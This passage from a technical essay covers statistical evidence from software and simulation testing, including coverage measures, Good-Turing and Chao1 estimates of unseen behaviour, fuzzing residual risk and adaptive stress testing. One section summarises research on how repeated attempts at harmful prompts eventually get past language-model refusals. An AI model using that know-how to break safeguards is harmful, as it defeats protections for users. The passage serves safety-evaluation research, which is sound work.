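Hawkins and Alexander ran a comparison closer to commercial use, with a simulated car navigating a road network. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's starting point to its target, and divided each distance into six bins, giving 216 cells. One generator simulated only maps that would fill an empty cell, while the other used the same computing time to simulate every random map it produced.

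| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | about 80% | about 36% |
| Planted faults found, out of seven | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

The coverage-guided generator reached more than twice as many situations but found no additional faults. In further runs at different levels of coverage, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault. The clearest gain was on two faults that appeared only while the car was overtaking, which the guided maps revealed 16 percentage points more often. Hawkins and Alexander think this was because the guided maps tended to have longer journeys, with more chances to overtake.

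This was a weak test of coverage. The car was so unreliable that it had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, so the researchers used only the seven of their 20 faults that were easy enough to detect above this noise. That left random testing little room to do worse. The researchers expect coverage to help more with mature systems and with faults that depend on several properties at once, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

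### What an empty cell reveals

Even critics of coverage accept that low coverage is informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but not as a target. If no run combines loose credit with late deliveries, a clean result is no evidence against a failure that needs both. Running the combination once gives some chance of detecting that failure, but not necessarily a high one.

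One run can represent a whole cell only if every situation in the cell produces the same behaviour, whether faulty or correct. Hawkins and Alexander call this assumption a uniformity hypothesis. In the marketplace, a cell for "10 to 15 lenders" would violate the assumption if chains of ten defaults began only at 14 lenders. A run with 11 lenders would cover the cell but miss the failure.

Making the list can also help before any test runs. Hawkins and Alexander suggest that people who write down terrain, weather and other vehicles may think of cases that the designers overlooked. They can still forget something, and the coverage percentage won't reveal the omission. Statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen, but they do so from the behaviours that tests have produced, not from the checklist.

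Deciding how much coverage is enough is harder. Tahir and Alexander's *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes coverage as a practical way to choose inputs and decide when to stop. But practitioners from several companies who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established method for determining when scenario coverage is sufficient.

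### Coverage weighted by probability

Ordinary coverage counts common and rare situations equally. A tester can instead calculate weighted coverage by adding up the deployment probabilities of the categories tested. In the German motorway data, the five most common of the ten categories contain 94% of the scenarios. Testing only those five or only the five rarest gives an unweighted coverage of 50% in both cases, but the weighted coverage is 94% for the common five and 6% for the rare five.

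Weighted coverage can support a claim about the failure probability. If W is the weighted coverage and q is the failure probability within the covered categories, then

p ≤ W × q + (1 − W),

because in the worst case every situation in the untested categories fails. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent scenarios from the five common categories, in proportion to their frequency, and sees no failure. The 95% bound on q is 0.3%, but the bound on p is 0.94 × 0.3% + 6%, or about 6.2%. Drawing the same 1,000 scenarios from all ten categories would have given a bound of 0.3% on p itself. Leaving out the rare categories therefore makes the bound about 20 times worse, even though weighted coverage was 94%.

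Full unweighted coverage shows that the tests have tried every kind of situation on the list. This doesn't bound the failure probability, but it is more useful than weighted coverage when nobody knows how often each situation will arise, or when the frequencies may change after release. In the marketplace with the one-in-2,000 shock to demand, tests that include every kind of demand except the shock have a weighted coverage of 99.95%, even though they miss the condition that causes three quarters of the failures. Their unweighted coverage on a two-item list of "ordinary demand" and "shock" is 50%, which makes the gap obvious.

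### Coverage weighted by likely faults

A test is also more valuable where a fault is likely, serious and easy to observe. *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process* (Stoelinga and Timmer, 2009) combines all three in a measure called *actual coverage*. For each behaviour, the tester estimates a severity w, the probability π that the developers implemented it wrongly, and the probability f that a faulty version gives a wrong response on any one attempt. After n correct responses, π falls as it would after a clean search with a detection rate of 1 − (1 − f)^n. The behaviour's credit is the proportional fall in π, and behaviours with higher severity count for more.

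In one example, a vending machine should give tea or coffee for 20 cents, then do nothing until the next coin. Two tests each insert 20 cents. The first observes tea, and the second observes coffee and then checks that nothing else comes out.

| Behaviour | Severity | Fault probability before | Correct responses | Fault probability after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink after 20 cents | 22.5 | 5% | 2 | 1.9% | 63% |
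| Nothing after the coffee | 32.4 | 1% | 1 | 0.6% | 40% |

Ordinary coverage would count both behaviours as fully covered, but weighting by severity reduces their combined credit to 49%, because a faulty machine often responds correctly by chance.

Stoelinga and Timmer also calculate the remaining *risk*, the expected total severity of the faults still in the machine. These two tests lower it by 0.84, from 10 to 9.16. The best pair of tests of the same length would lower it by about 1.73 on average, roughly twice as much. Both tests in that pair insert 10 cents instead of 20, because the machine's response to 10 cents is the most likely to be faulty and its faults are the easiest to detect.

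The answer depends on estimates that the tests don't provide. Stoelinga and Timmer suggest estimating fault probabilities from a program's change history or the complexity of its code, and checking how much the result changes if the estimates are wrong. They also assume that faults in different behaviours are independent, which they acknowledge is strict. The assumption fits the marketplace poorly if all 30 agents run on the same language model, because a flaw that makes one agent lend too freely may be present in all the others.

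## Discovery curves and the estimate of what remains unseen

A coverage checklist contains only what somebody thought of beforehand. The marketplace team can also make a list afterwards by reading the logs of its 1,000 random runs and sorting the runs by what happened. In one kind of run, prices fall but every agent stays solvent. In another, a single lender ends up financing most of the trade. Each run belongs to exactly one kind, and the team adds a new kind whenever a run fits none of the existing kinds. Suppose the team finds 40 kinds, of which 8 appeared in only one run and 4 in exactly two.

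Ecologists have data of the same form. They catch insects in a rain forest, sort them by species, and estimate how much they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test run as a captured insect and the kind of behaviour in that run as its species. Species caught hundreds of times provide almost no information about those nobody has caught, so the estimates rely on species caught once or twice. Böhme's main hypothesis is that a program's rare behaviours are just as informative about its undiscovered ones.

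### The chance that the next run is new

The *unseen mass* is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. It is also the chance that the next run will show a new kind. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the unseen mass is

f₁ / n.

For the marketplace, the estimate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, when they needed to estimate the chance that a message used a key they had not seen before.

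The estimate works because the runs are independent draws from one distribution, which makes each equally likely to have come last. Eight of the 1,000 runs showed a kind of behaviour that no other run showed, so any of those eight would have been a discovery if it had come last. The chance that the last run showed something new was therefore 8 in 1,000.

The same result follows from algebra. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n runs with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Each term is the probability of a kind times the chance that n − 1 runs all miss it, so the sum is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 runs.

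The estimate is slightly too high on average because it estimates the unseen mass as it stood one run earlier. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) derives an exact series for the expected unseen mass, whose first term is f₁/n. The second term subtracts the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by the number of possible pairs of runs. Here that is 4/499,500, which lowers the estimate from 0.8% to 0.7992%.

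Chance matters far more. The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here it is 0.4%, so the unseen mass could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6%. The estimate improves with more data. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates 2,000 Enigma messages with keys of unequal popularity. Of these keys, 802 appeared once, giving an estimate of 40.1%, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 messages used a key not seen in the first 2,000.

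### The number of kinds

The team may also want to know how many kinds of behaviour exist. The *Chao1* estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, adds an estimate of the unseen kinds to the number already seen:

kinds seen + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂).

For the marketplace, the formula gives 40 + 0.999 × 64/8, or about 48. It is easiest to understand if the rare kinds are all equally likely. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears once on average in 1,000 runs. Under the Poisson distribution, for every eight such kinds seen once, about four should be seen twice and about eight not at all. Those eight unseen kinds would have a total probability of 0.8%, which matches the Good-Turing estimate.

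If the rare kinds have unequal probabilities, Chao1 tends to underestimate the total. Suppose the marketplace also had 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a billion. They would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 runs, so the estimate would still be 48. The unseen mass would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. A team can therefore estimate the probability of seeing a new kind much more reliably than the number of unseen kinds.

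The two estimates also give a forecast that the team can check. By Chao's formula for extending a sample, another 1,000 runs should reveal about five of the eight missing kinds. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample.

### Two figures from the same 1,000 runs

The same runs gave a zero-failure bound of 0.3%, less than half the estimated unseen mass. The two figures are compatible because they concern different events. The bound is an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the probability that a run ends in a chain of ten defaults. The unseen-mass figure is a best estimate of the probability that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour, harmless or not.

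If every failure would appear as a new kind of behaviour, the failure probability can't exceed the unseen mass. Böhme proposes using this to assess the risk left after a search that found no failure. But if the team has already defined the failure and can reliably detect it, the zero-failure bound is usually better. That bound is about 3/n, so the unseen-mass estimate, f₁/n, is lower only when fewer than three kinds have appeared exactly once, and an estimate from so few kinds is very uncertain. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, which no finite number of runs can justify as a bound.

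Unseen mass is more useful for problems that nobody has defined. Suppose a group of imitators could buy up the entire supply of one good. The zero-failure bound covers only chains of defaults, so it doesn't apply here, but the buying would count as a new kind of behaviour. An unseen mass of 0.8% means the team should expect a kind of behaviour it hasn't seen before about once in every 125 runs.

Both figures describe the distribution that produced the runs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply f₁/n to reports from people trying out software before its release. If each report is an independent encounter by a user, the result estimates the share of users who would meet a defect that nobody has reported. Applied to a fuzzer's inputs, the same formula estimates how likely the fuzzer is to hit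 a new defect, and those inputs may have little in common with how people use the program. The method also needs a record of every encounter, because merging duplicate reports makes every defect look as if it appeared once.

The estimate f₁/n is conservative only on average, though they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen mass 27.7%. In individual samples, the estimate was at least as high as the truth only 53% of the time, far less often than a 95% bound would require. They also argue that it covers defects hidden behind other defects, but it does so only for the version that users tested. If a tenth of users crash at sign-in, fixing that crash lets them reach parts of the program they have never used, and the earlier count can't cover the defects they find there.

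### Failures that look like ordinary behaviour

The premise that every failure would appear as a new kind can easily be false. Suppose the team sorts runs only by which of the four agent types made a profit. There are 16 possible patterns, and after 1,000 runs each has appeared many times, so the unseen mass is zero. Chains of ten defaults might still occur in 0.2% of runs, with the same profit patterns as other runs, and there would be about a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 runs contained one.

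The Fuzzing Book's classification of program behaviour has the same weakness. It groups inputs by the set of statements they execute, ignoring order and repetition, so "a+b" and "a+b+c" belong to the same kind. If a program crashed only after executing one statement a thousand times, the crashing input could fall into a kind that testers had already seen.

Böhme and the Fuzzing Book deal with this by splitting every kind into two, one for runs that fail and one for runs that don't. If no run has failed, all the failing kinds are still unseen, so the premise is true by definition. This fixes the logic, but it doesn't help a team that has found no failures, because splitting the 16 profit patterns then changes none of the counts and the estimate is still zero.

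The reason is that the Good-Turing estimate is right on average over all possible searches. In 27% of searches of this marketplace, exactly one run would fail. If failing runs form a single new kind, that run would add 0.1% to the estimate even though the kind had now been seen. In the 14% of searches with no failure, the estimate would be zero and the true unseen mass 0.2%. These errors cancel across repeated searches, since 27% of 0.1% is about 14% of 0.2%. But a team that has found no failure knows its estimate is too low. The zero-failure bound of 0.3% would still be correct.

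A very fine classification has the opposite problem. If the team treats every distinct transcript as its own kind, all 1,000 runs are probably unique, which makes the estimated unseen mass 100%. The categories have to be fine enough to separate failing runs from ordinary ones, but coarse enough for ordinary behaviour to recur.

### Behaviours that appear together

The marketplace team assigned each run to one kind, but testers often record many behaviours per run, such as every block of code that a program executes. In that case, f₁/n estimates the average number of new behaviours in the next run. This can be much larger than the chance of seeing anything new, because behaviours tend to occur together.

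Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 runs, four blocks of code have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program, where one block leads to about a thousand others. The number of blocks seen once jumps to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

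Their correction, which they take from the statisticians Ma and Chao, is to count runs instead of behaviours:

number of runs containing at least one behaviour seen exactly once / n.

In the example, three of the 100 runs qualify, so the estimate is 0.03. The thousand linked blocks add only one to the count. Likewise, if the marketplace team recorded several behaviours per run and all eight rare ones came from the same run, the corrected estimate would be 0.1% instead of 0.8%.

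Lee and Böhme tested this on eight real programs, using a fuzzer they had modified not to learn from earlier runs. They estimated the chance of reaching new code over 24 hours, then ran the fuzzer for up to 24 more to see how often it did, and repeated the experiment 20 times for each program. In one experiment on Freetype2, a font-display library, 425 blocks had appeared exactly once after 24 hours, but they came from only 59 runs. In the next batch of the same size, 58 runs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the median error of the corrected estimate was about a fifth that of the ordinary estimate. The improvement ranged from a factor of about 60 for the database Sqlite3 to almost nothing for the image library Libpng, where the rare blocks mostly came from different runs.

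The error has a direct cost if a tester stops once the estimate falls below a threshold.

| Program and threshold | Threshold truly reached | Corrected estimate reaches it | Ordinary estimate reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3, 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 356 minutes |
| Sqlite3, 1 in 10,000 | 329 minutes | 348 minutes | Not within 24 hours |
| Freetype2, 1 in 10,000 | 93 minutes | 92 minutes | 355 minutes |
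| Libpng, 1 in 10 million | 292 minutes | 539 minutes | 565 minutes |

Lee and Böhme conclude that the ordinary estimate wastes about seven times as much testing time as the corrected one. An exception is Libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, where both estimates were hundreds of times too late in reaching a threshold of 1 in 100 million. The researchers never let the count in either formula fall below one, so neither estimate could reach that threshold in fewer than 100 million runs.

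Even the corrected figure greatly overstates the chance of a new crash. On four programs with real crashes to find, it was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance, and the ordinary estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times too high. Most new behaviour in these programs was harmless. The comparison used a fuzzer that did not learn from earlier runs, and both estimates were much less accurate when the fuzzer used those runs to choose later ones.

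### How many failures a larger budget finds

A *discovery curve* shows how many distinct behaviours or failures a search has found as its effort increases. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds found after n runs is

S(n) = the sum over all kinds of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

When each run belongs to exactly one kind, the expected number of new kinds found by one more run equals the expected unseen mass, which is the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. The slope of the discovery curve and the Good-Turing estimate therefore measure the same quantity.

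The curve's shape depends on how the failure probabilities are spread. The table compares two systems. The first has one failure, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second has eight, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100 million.

| Runs | Chance of finding the single failure | Expected number found of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.7 |
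| 10,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.7 |

About a hundredfold increase in effort takes the search from almost certainly missing the single failure to almost certainly finding it. For the eight failures, each tenfold increase finds one more.

For small p, the chance of missing a failure in n runs, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), which depends only on np. Ten times as many runs are therefore as likely to find a failure of probability p/10 as the original runs were to find one of probability p. If failure probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with c failures in every tenfold range, a tenfold increase in runs adds c to the expected number found. With three failures per range, a team that goes from 1,000 to 10,000 runs should find about three more, and it needs another 90,000 runs to find the next three. This continues until the search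 reaches the rarest failures.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found curves close to this shape in real software. They ran one fuzzer for six hours on 263 open-source programs and on a set of 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability. They ran another for four days on six further programs. The experiments used more than four years of processor time in total. They wanted to know how many more vulnerabilities a fuzzer would find in a fixed time on more machines. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling time, counting what one machine found in eight minutes as what eight machines would find in one minute.

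On the programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.6% of the variation in one-minute campaigns with up to 256 machines, and 97.3% in eight-minute campaigns with up to 32. For the 263 programs, a straight line explained 98.8% of the variation in how many campaigns ended in a crash, but those campaigns used at most eight machines, and many other slowly rising curves would fit about as well over so short a range.

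Böhme and Falk also report that more machines find the same vulnerabilities proportionally faster. They say 512 machines find in less than a minute what one machine finds in almost six hours. The shorter time is just the one-machine time divided by 512, so it isn't separate evidence. Real machines would do worse, because the calculation assumes that they share every discovery instantly.

To explain the logarithmic curve, they simulated up to 1,000 kinds of behaviour with probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 32 successive halvings. With 1,000 kinds, about 31 fall in each halving, so each doubling of effort should find about 31 more. The simulated curve was nearly straight with 1,000 kinds, and with only one it had the same S-shape as the curve for the single failure in the table. An even spread is therefore enough to produce the observed curves, but other distributions could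 produce similar ones.

### Fast for each problem, slow on average

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts to make a language model misbehave. If each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability r, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when researchers averaged over many requests in earlier experiments, the share that had not yet succeeded after k attempts fell much more slowly, roughly as a *power law*, k^(−b) for some constant b.

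Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalysed repeated attempts at 159 harmful prompts and 128 mathematics problems. The curve for each individual prompt or problem was exponential, as the formula predicts. The average across prompts or problems followed a power law because a few had extremely low success rates, and after many attempts these few made up nearly all of those still without a success.

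Suppose the prompts' success rates, r, are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that a prompt fails k times in a row is (1 − r)^k, which averages 1/(k + 1) across prompts, so 1% of prompts have not succeeded after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. By contrast, a single prompt with a success rate of 0.1 has a 0.003% chance of failing 99 times in a row.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to r^(b − 1). The uniform case has b = 1. If b is 0.5, very low rates are more common than in the uniform case, and cutting the unsuccessful share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. An even spread on a logarithmic scale is the limiting case, b = 0. That distribution needs a lowest rate above zero, and once the number of attempts is well above one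 divided by that rate, the curve falls exponentially again.

For one model, Llama 3 8B, the unsuccessful share fell faster than any power law. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very difficult prompts slowed the average decline.

For the marketplace, each kind of failure corresponds to a prompt and each random run to an attempt. The failures a team has found so far are mostly the common ones. If it reproduces one of them within a few hundred runs, it would be too optimistic to expect another few thousand to find everything else.

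### What a flat curve can mean

A flat discovery curve is good evidence that the next run from the same distribution is unlikely to show anything new, but much weaker evidence that little remains to find. In the example with eight failures, going from 100,000 to 200,000 runs finds only a third of a new failure on average, so the curve looks almost level on a linear axis, even though about three failures remain unfound at 100,000 runs. Together these have a probability of roughly 1 in 200,000 per run. That may be acceptable for one marketplace, but an operator with a million marketplaces would expect them to occur about five times in total. Plotting the curve against the logarithm of the number of runs makes the continuing rise visible.

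The time since the last discovery is a poor measure of how flat a discovery curve has become, because a single gap can be short or long by luck. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. The last new path through the program had been found 18 minutes earlier at the 12-hour mark, and only 31 seconds earlier at the 24-hour mark. Yet between those two points, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path fell from about 7 in a million to 8 in ten million. That estimate is more reliable because it uses the whole record.

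A curve can also level off because the search has found everything it can reach. Ecologists have the same problem with a net that lets small insects through, since more sweeps will not catch them. If the marketplace simulator never generates refunds, the team can run it until no new behaviour appears and still know nothing about chains of defaults that start with a refund. A coarse classification has a similar effect, because with 16 profit patterns the curve cannot rise above 16, whatever else the agents do.

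A flat stretch also doesn't guarantee that the curve will stay flat. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme forecast 71.7% for five minutes later. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to the fuzzer learning from its discoveries. Random testing can produce such jumps without any learning. The team's first 1,000 runs may well include none of the rare shocks to demand. Even if the curve has flattened by then, the first few shocks could add several new kinds of behaviour.

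If a search finds no failures, its discovery curve stays at zero throughout, so the curve's shape adds no information beyond the zero-failure bound.

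## What an unsuccessful guided search shows

The marketplace team also has a null result from adaptive stress testing, but using the rule of three to calculate a bound from it would be a mistake. Suppose the guided search simulated 10,000 episodes without producing a chain of ten defaults. The rule would give an upper limit of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, a tenth of the bound from the 1,000 random runs.

The calculation isn't valid. The rule of three takes the chance of a clean record to be (1 − p)^n, with the same p for every run. In a guided search, it is instead

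(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ),

where cᵢ is the chance that run i fails, given the results of all the runs before it. These chances change during the search, because the program uses earlier results to choose later runs. They also differ from p, because the program doesn't draw situations from the deployment distribution. Even if every c were the same, 10,000 clean runs would only bound the failure rate among the situations this particular search tends to try.

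Bartocci and colleagues write that a search that finds no violations "gives little information about design correctness". That is a sensible default, but some unsuccessful searches are much more informative than others.

### A slope and a cliff

Suppose one setting, a number from 1 to 1,000, fully describes a simplified marketplace. Unpaid debt at the end of a run rises steadily from setting 1 to setting 600, falls steadily to zero at setting 901, and stays at zero up to 1,000. The search starts at a random setting, tries the settings on either side, and moves whenever one of them leaves more unpaid debt. If it starts at 901 or below, it reaches setting 600 within about 1,200 runs. A search that starts above 901 stays where it is, because neither neighbouring setting leaves more debt.

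The table compares two places where a failure might be. In one version of the marketplace, only setting 600, which is very rare in deployment, fails. In the other, settings 951 to 955 fail, and there are no warning signs at the surrounding settings.

| Failing settings | Probability in deployment | Chance that 10,000 random runs find the failure | Chance that the guided search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
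| 600 | 1 in a million | 1% | 90% |
| 951 to 955 | 1 in 200 | Over 99.9% | 0.7% |

The rule of three is wrong in both cases, in opposite directions. If the failure is at the top of the slope, its true probability is 300 times lower than the supposed bound of 0.03%. A team that initially gave such a failure a 0.5 probability of existing could lower that to 0.09 after the guided search found nothing, but only to 0.498 after 10,000 random runs found nothing. If the failure is on the flat part, its true probability is about 17 times higher than the supposed bound. The search usually climbs the slope and spends its remaining 8,800 or more runs around setting 600, so finding nothing is almost no evidence about settings 951 to 955.

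Splitting the budget works better than either method alone. With 5,000 random runs and one guided search of 5,000 runs, the team would have a 90% chance of finding the first failure and would almost certainly find the second. If it found neither, the random runs would still give a valid upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate.

Search programs used in practice have some protection against getting stuck. The tree search that Lee and colleagues use for adaptive stress testing adds a bonus for paths it has tried less often, so that it doesn't settle too early on the best one found so far. This helps, but 10,000 runs can't visit every part of a 30-dimensional space, whatever the bonus.

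### A search that improves as it runs

Guidance helps most when the search can detect partial progress. In a talk on fuzzing, Böhme (2023) gave the example of a program that crashes only on the input "bad!" and checks the four characters one at a time. Each character can take 256 values, so random search takes about 4 billion attempts on average to find the crash.

A guided fuzzer starts from a random four-character input, changes one character at a time, and stores any input that gets further through the program's checks. To pass the first check, it must pick the first character (a 1 in 4 chance) and change it to "b" (a 1 in 256 chance), which takes 1,024 attempts on average. It then has two stored inputs and picks the better one half the time, so the second step takes 2,048 attempts. The last two steps take 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of about 10,000. Böhme reports that favouring stored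 inputs that reach rarely visited parts of the program reduces this total to about 4,000.

If 50,000 guided inputs caused no crash, a tester could practically rule out a crash of this kind, because a guided search of that length would miss it less than once in 10,000 campaigns. The same number of random inputs would find it only about once in 86,000 campaigns.

If the program instead compares all four characters in a single step, a partial match gets no further than a complete mismatch, so the fuzzer never stores a second input. Changing one character of its starting input can produce only 1,020 other inputs. Unless "bad!" is one of them, the fuzzer will never crash the program, however long it runs, and its log will still record 50,000 inputs and no crash.

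### Adaptive bias

In the version that checks one character at a time, the fuzzer usually can't crash the program at first, because its starting input is several changes away from "bad!". Once it has stored an input that begins with "bad", each attempt has a 1 in 4,096 chance of causing the crash. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this increase in the chance of finding a particular error as the search goes on *adaptive bias*.

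Estimators for random testing, such as the Good-Turing formula, assume that this chance stays constant. They therefore give full weight to early runs, when the search was worse at finding the error. Suppose the marketplace search takes 10,000 runs to find that bankrupting the largest buyer sets off long chains, and that one run in 100 fails from then on. If the team stopped then, the rule of three would put the next run's chance of failing below 0.03%, but the actual chance would be 1%.

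Böhme and colleagues found that such estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who stops once the estimate falls below her limit might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

That risk applies to the fuzzer's next input, not to what users will encounter, and it depends heavily on the search method. On Sqlite3, Lee and Böhme measured the average chance that an input would reach new code as about 1 in 10,000 without guidance and about 1 in 10 with it.

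Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction, which Lee and Böhme later tested on guided 24-hour campaigns against eight programs. One, the *reset* estimator, counts only the behaviours seen exactly once since the fuzzer last stored a new input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. Part of the reason may be that the formula, as Lee and Böhme write it, divides this recent count by the number of inputs since the start of the campaign.

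The *mean local* estimator makes a separate estimate for each stored input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. The result was typically about 70 times too high. Counting linked behaviours only once, as Lee and Böhme do for random testing, reduced this to about 33 times. Part of the remaining error arises because the formula gives a newly stored input a discovery chance of at least one half until the fuzzer has tried it. When the estimate is used to decide when to stop, one that is 33 times too high wastes computing time, but one that is 2,600 times too low could end the search far too early.

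Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tried to forecast how quickly a guided fuzzer would find new code later in its campaign (*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2024). They divided the campaign into short stretches, within which the search changes relatively little, and shuffled the order of the records in each stretch. Shuffling removes the trend, so an estimator for random testing can reasonably be used on each stretch. Plotted against time on log-log axes, the estimates lay roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extended into the future.

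The new method was tested on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each, and compared with a standard forecasting formula from ecology. The formula's forecasts were too low on every program but one. On four of the five programs, the new method's error was at least ten times smaller than the formula's, especially after the first 50 hours.

The new forecasts still had sizeable errors. For the font library Freetype2, the researchers forecast when discovery would slow to a target of 0.52 new blocks of code per 15 minutes. At the time forecast by the new method, the fuzzer was typically still finding new blocks 72% faster than the target. At the time forecast by the ecological formula, it was finding them 149% faster.

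It is not yet clear how much of the error in such estimates comes from adaptive bias. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias as the number of new behaviours a guided fuzzer finds with its next input minus the number an unguided one finds. Liyanage and colleagues say it can make an estimate too high or too low. Attanayake and colleagues plan to measure it by running both fuzzers from the same starting inputs. Earlier work found that the bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, but they warn that it may also level off or grow again.

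### Adaptive stress testing against random sampling

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared adaptive stress testing with random sampling on commercial software still in development. The software uses a flight plan and wind conditions to predict the path the autopilot should follow. The researchers looked mainly for discrepancies in the length of the predicted path. Adaptive stress testing found more failures than random sampling, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. It also did better than the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution towards situations that came close to failing.

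These results are evidence that adaptive stress testing has a higher detection rate on software of this kind. They are not evidence that any system is safe, and they don't measure how often the search would miss the only failure in a marketplace. A higher failure count can also come from many variations on one fault. A comparison like this is informative only when at least one method finds a failure. If the only failure were in a part of the search space that neither method reached, both would score zero, and the experiment would not show what they had missed.

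Lee and colleagues used a version of the method that searches two systems in parallel for situations where the new one fails and the old one doesn't. They compared prototypes of ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-warning system it was designed to replace. The marketplace team could run the same comparison after changing the agents' language model. A null result would then cover only failures that the change introduced, not chains of ten that occur in both versions. Newly introduced failures are rarer than failures in general, so the search needs a higher detection rate for its null result to be equally convincing.

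### Claims about the search itself

An unsuccessful guided search can support four kinds of claim, each requiring more than the one before. The weakest is a *budget claim*, such as "this search found no failure in 10,000 runs". It requires only a complete record of the search program, its measure of near misses, its starting points, and every campaign the team launched, including abandoned ones.

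By repeating the search independently, the team can also forecast how likely another campaign is to find a failure. If it runs 20 campaigns with nothing carried over between them, it can treat each campaign as one trial, as Kaur recommends, and calculate a zero-failure bound with n = 20. If none of the 20 finds a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that another campaign of the same kind would have less than a 14% chance of finding one. This bound holds regardless of how the runs within a campaign depend on one another. After only one clean campaign, the bound is 95%.

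A claim relative to planted failures has the form "this search found 18 of 20 planted failures, and none in our system". The search must have the same settings and budget in both cases, and the planted failures must resemble the ones the team is worried about. Their position on the landscape matters too. If the team plants failures by loosening the lenders' credit limits, it may put every one at the top of a slope that the search already climbs. In the example with 1,000 settings, the team would then measure a detection rate of about 0.9 and wrongly apply it to the flat part of the landscape, where the real rate is 0.007. The team should therefore also plant failures that give no warning, such as a payment freeze that suddenly leaves every creditor unpaid.

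### No failure more likely than a threshold

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A null result can rule out failing situations with a probability above, say, one in a million only if the team can prove that the search found the best solution available to it. The tree search in Lee and colleagues' work converges on the best solution as the number of runs grows without limit, but it isn't guaranteed to have found that solution after 10,000 runs. Moss and colleagues changed the reward to include severity as well as probability, so the highest-scoring failure in their version may not be the most likely one.

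A team can sometimes support a threshold claim by trying every sufficiently likely situation. At most 1,000 situations can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose each of the 90 simulated days has an independent 1% chance of a shock to demand, nothing else varies, and the same sequence always gives the same outcome. There is one sequence with no shock, 90 with one, and 4,005 with two. If none of these 4,096 sequences ends in failure, any failing sequence must have at least three shocks, and so a probability of at most about 1 in 2.4 million.

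This is a strong claim about the most likely failure but a weak one about the overall failure probability, because the team has tried no sequences with three or more shocks, and those have a total probability of 6.2%. In the real marketplace, the agents' types and the language models' random choices also vary, so the list of likely situations would be much longer.

### Estimating probability with reweighted runs

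A claim about the failure probability requires the team to correct for the way it chose its runs. *Importance sampling* draws situations from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failing run less weight in proportion. If g(x) is the probability with which the sampler draws situation x, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of Pr(x)/g(x) over all failing runs.

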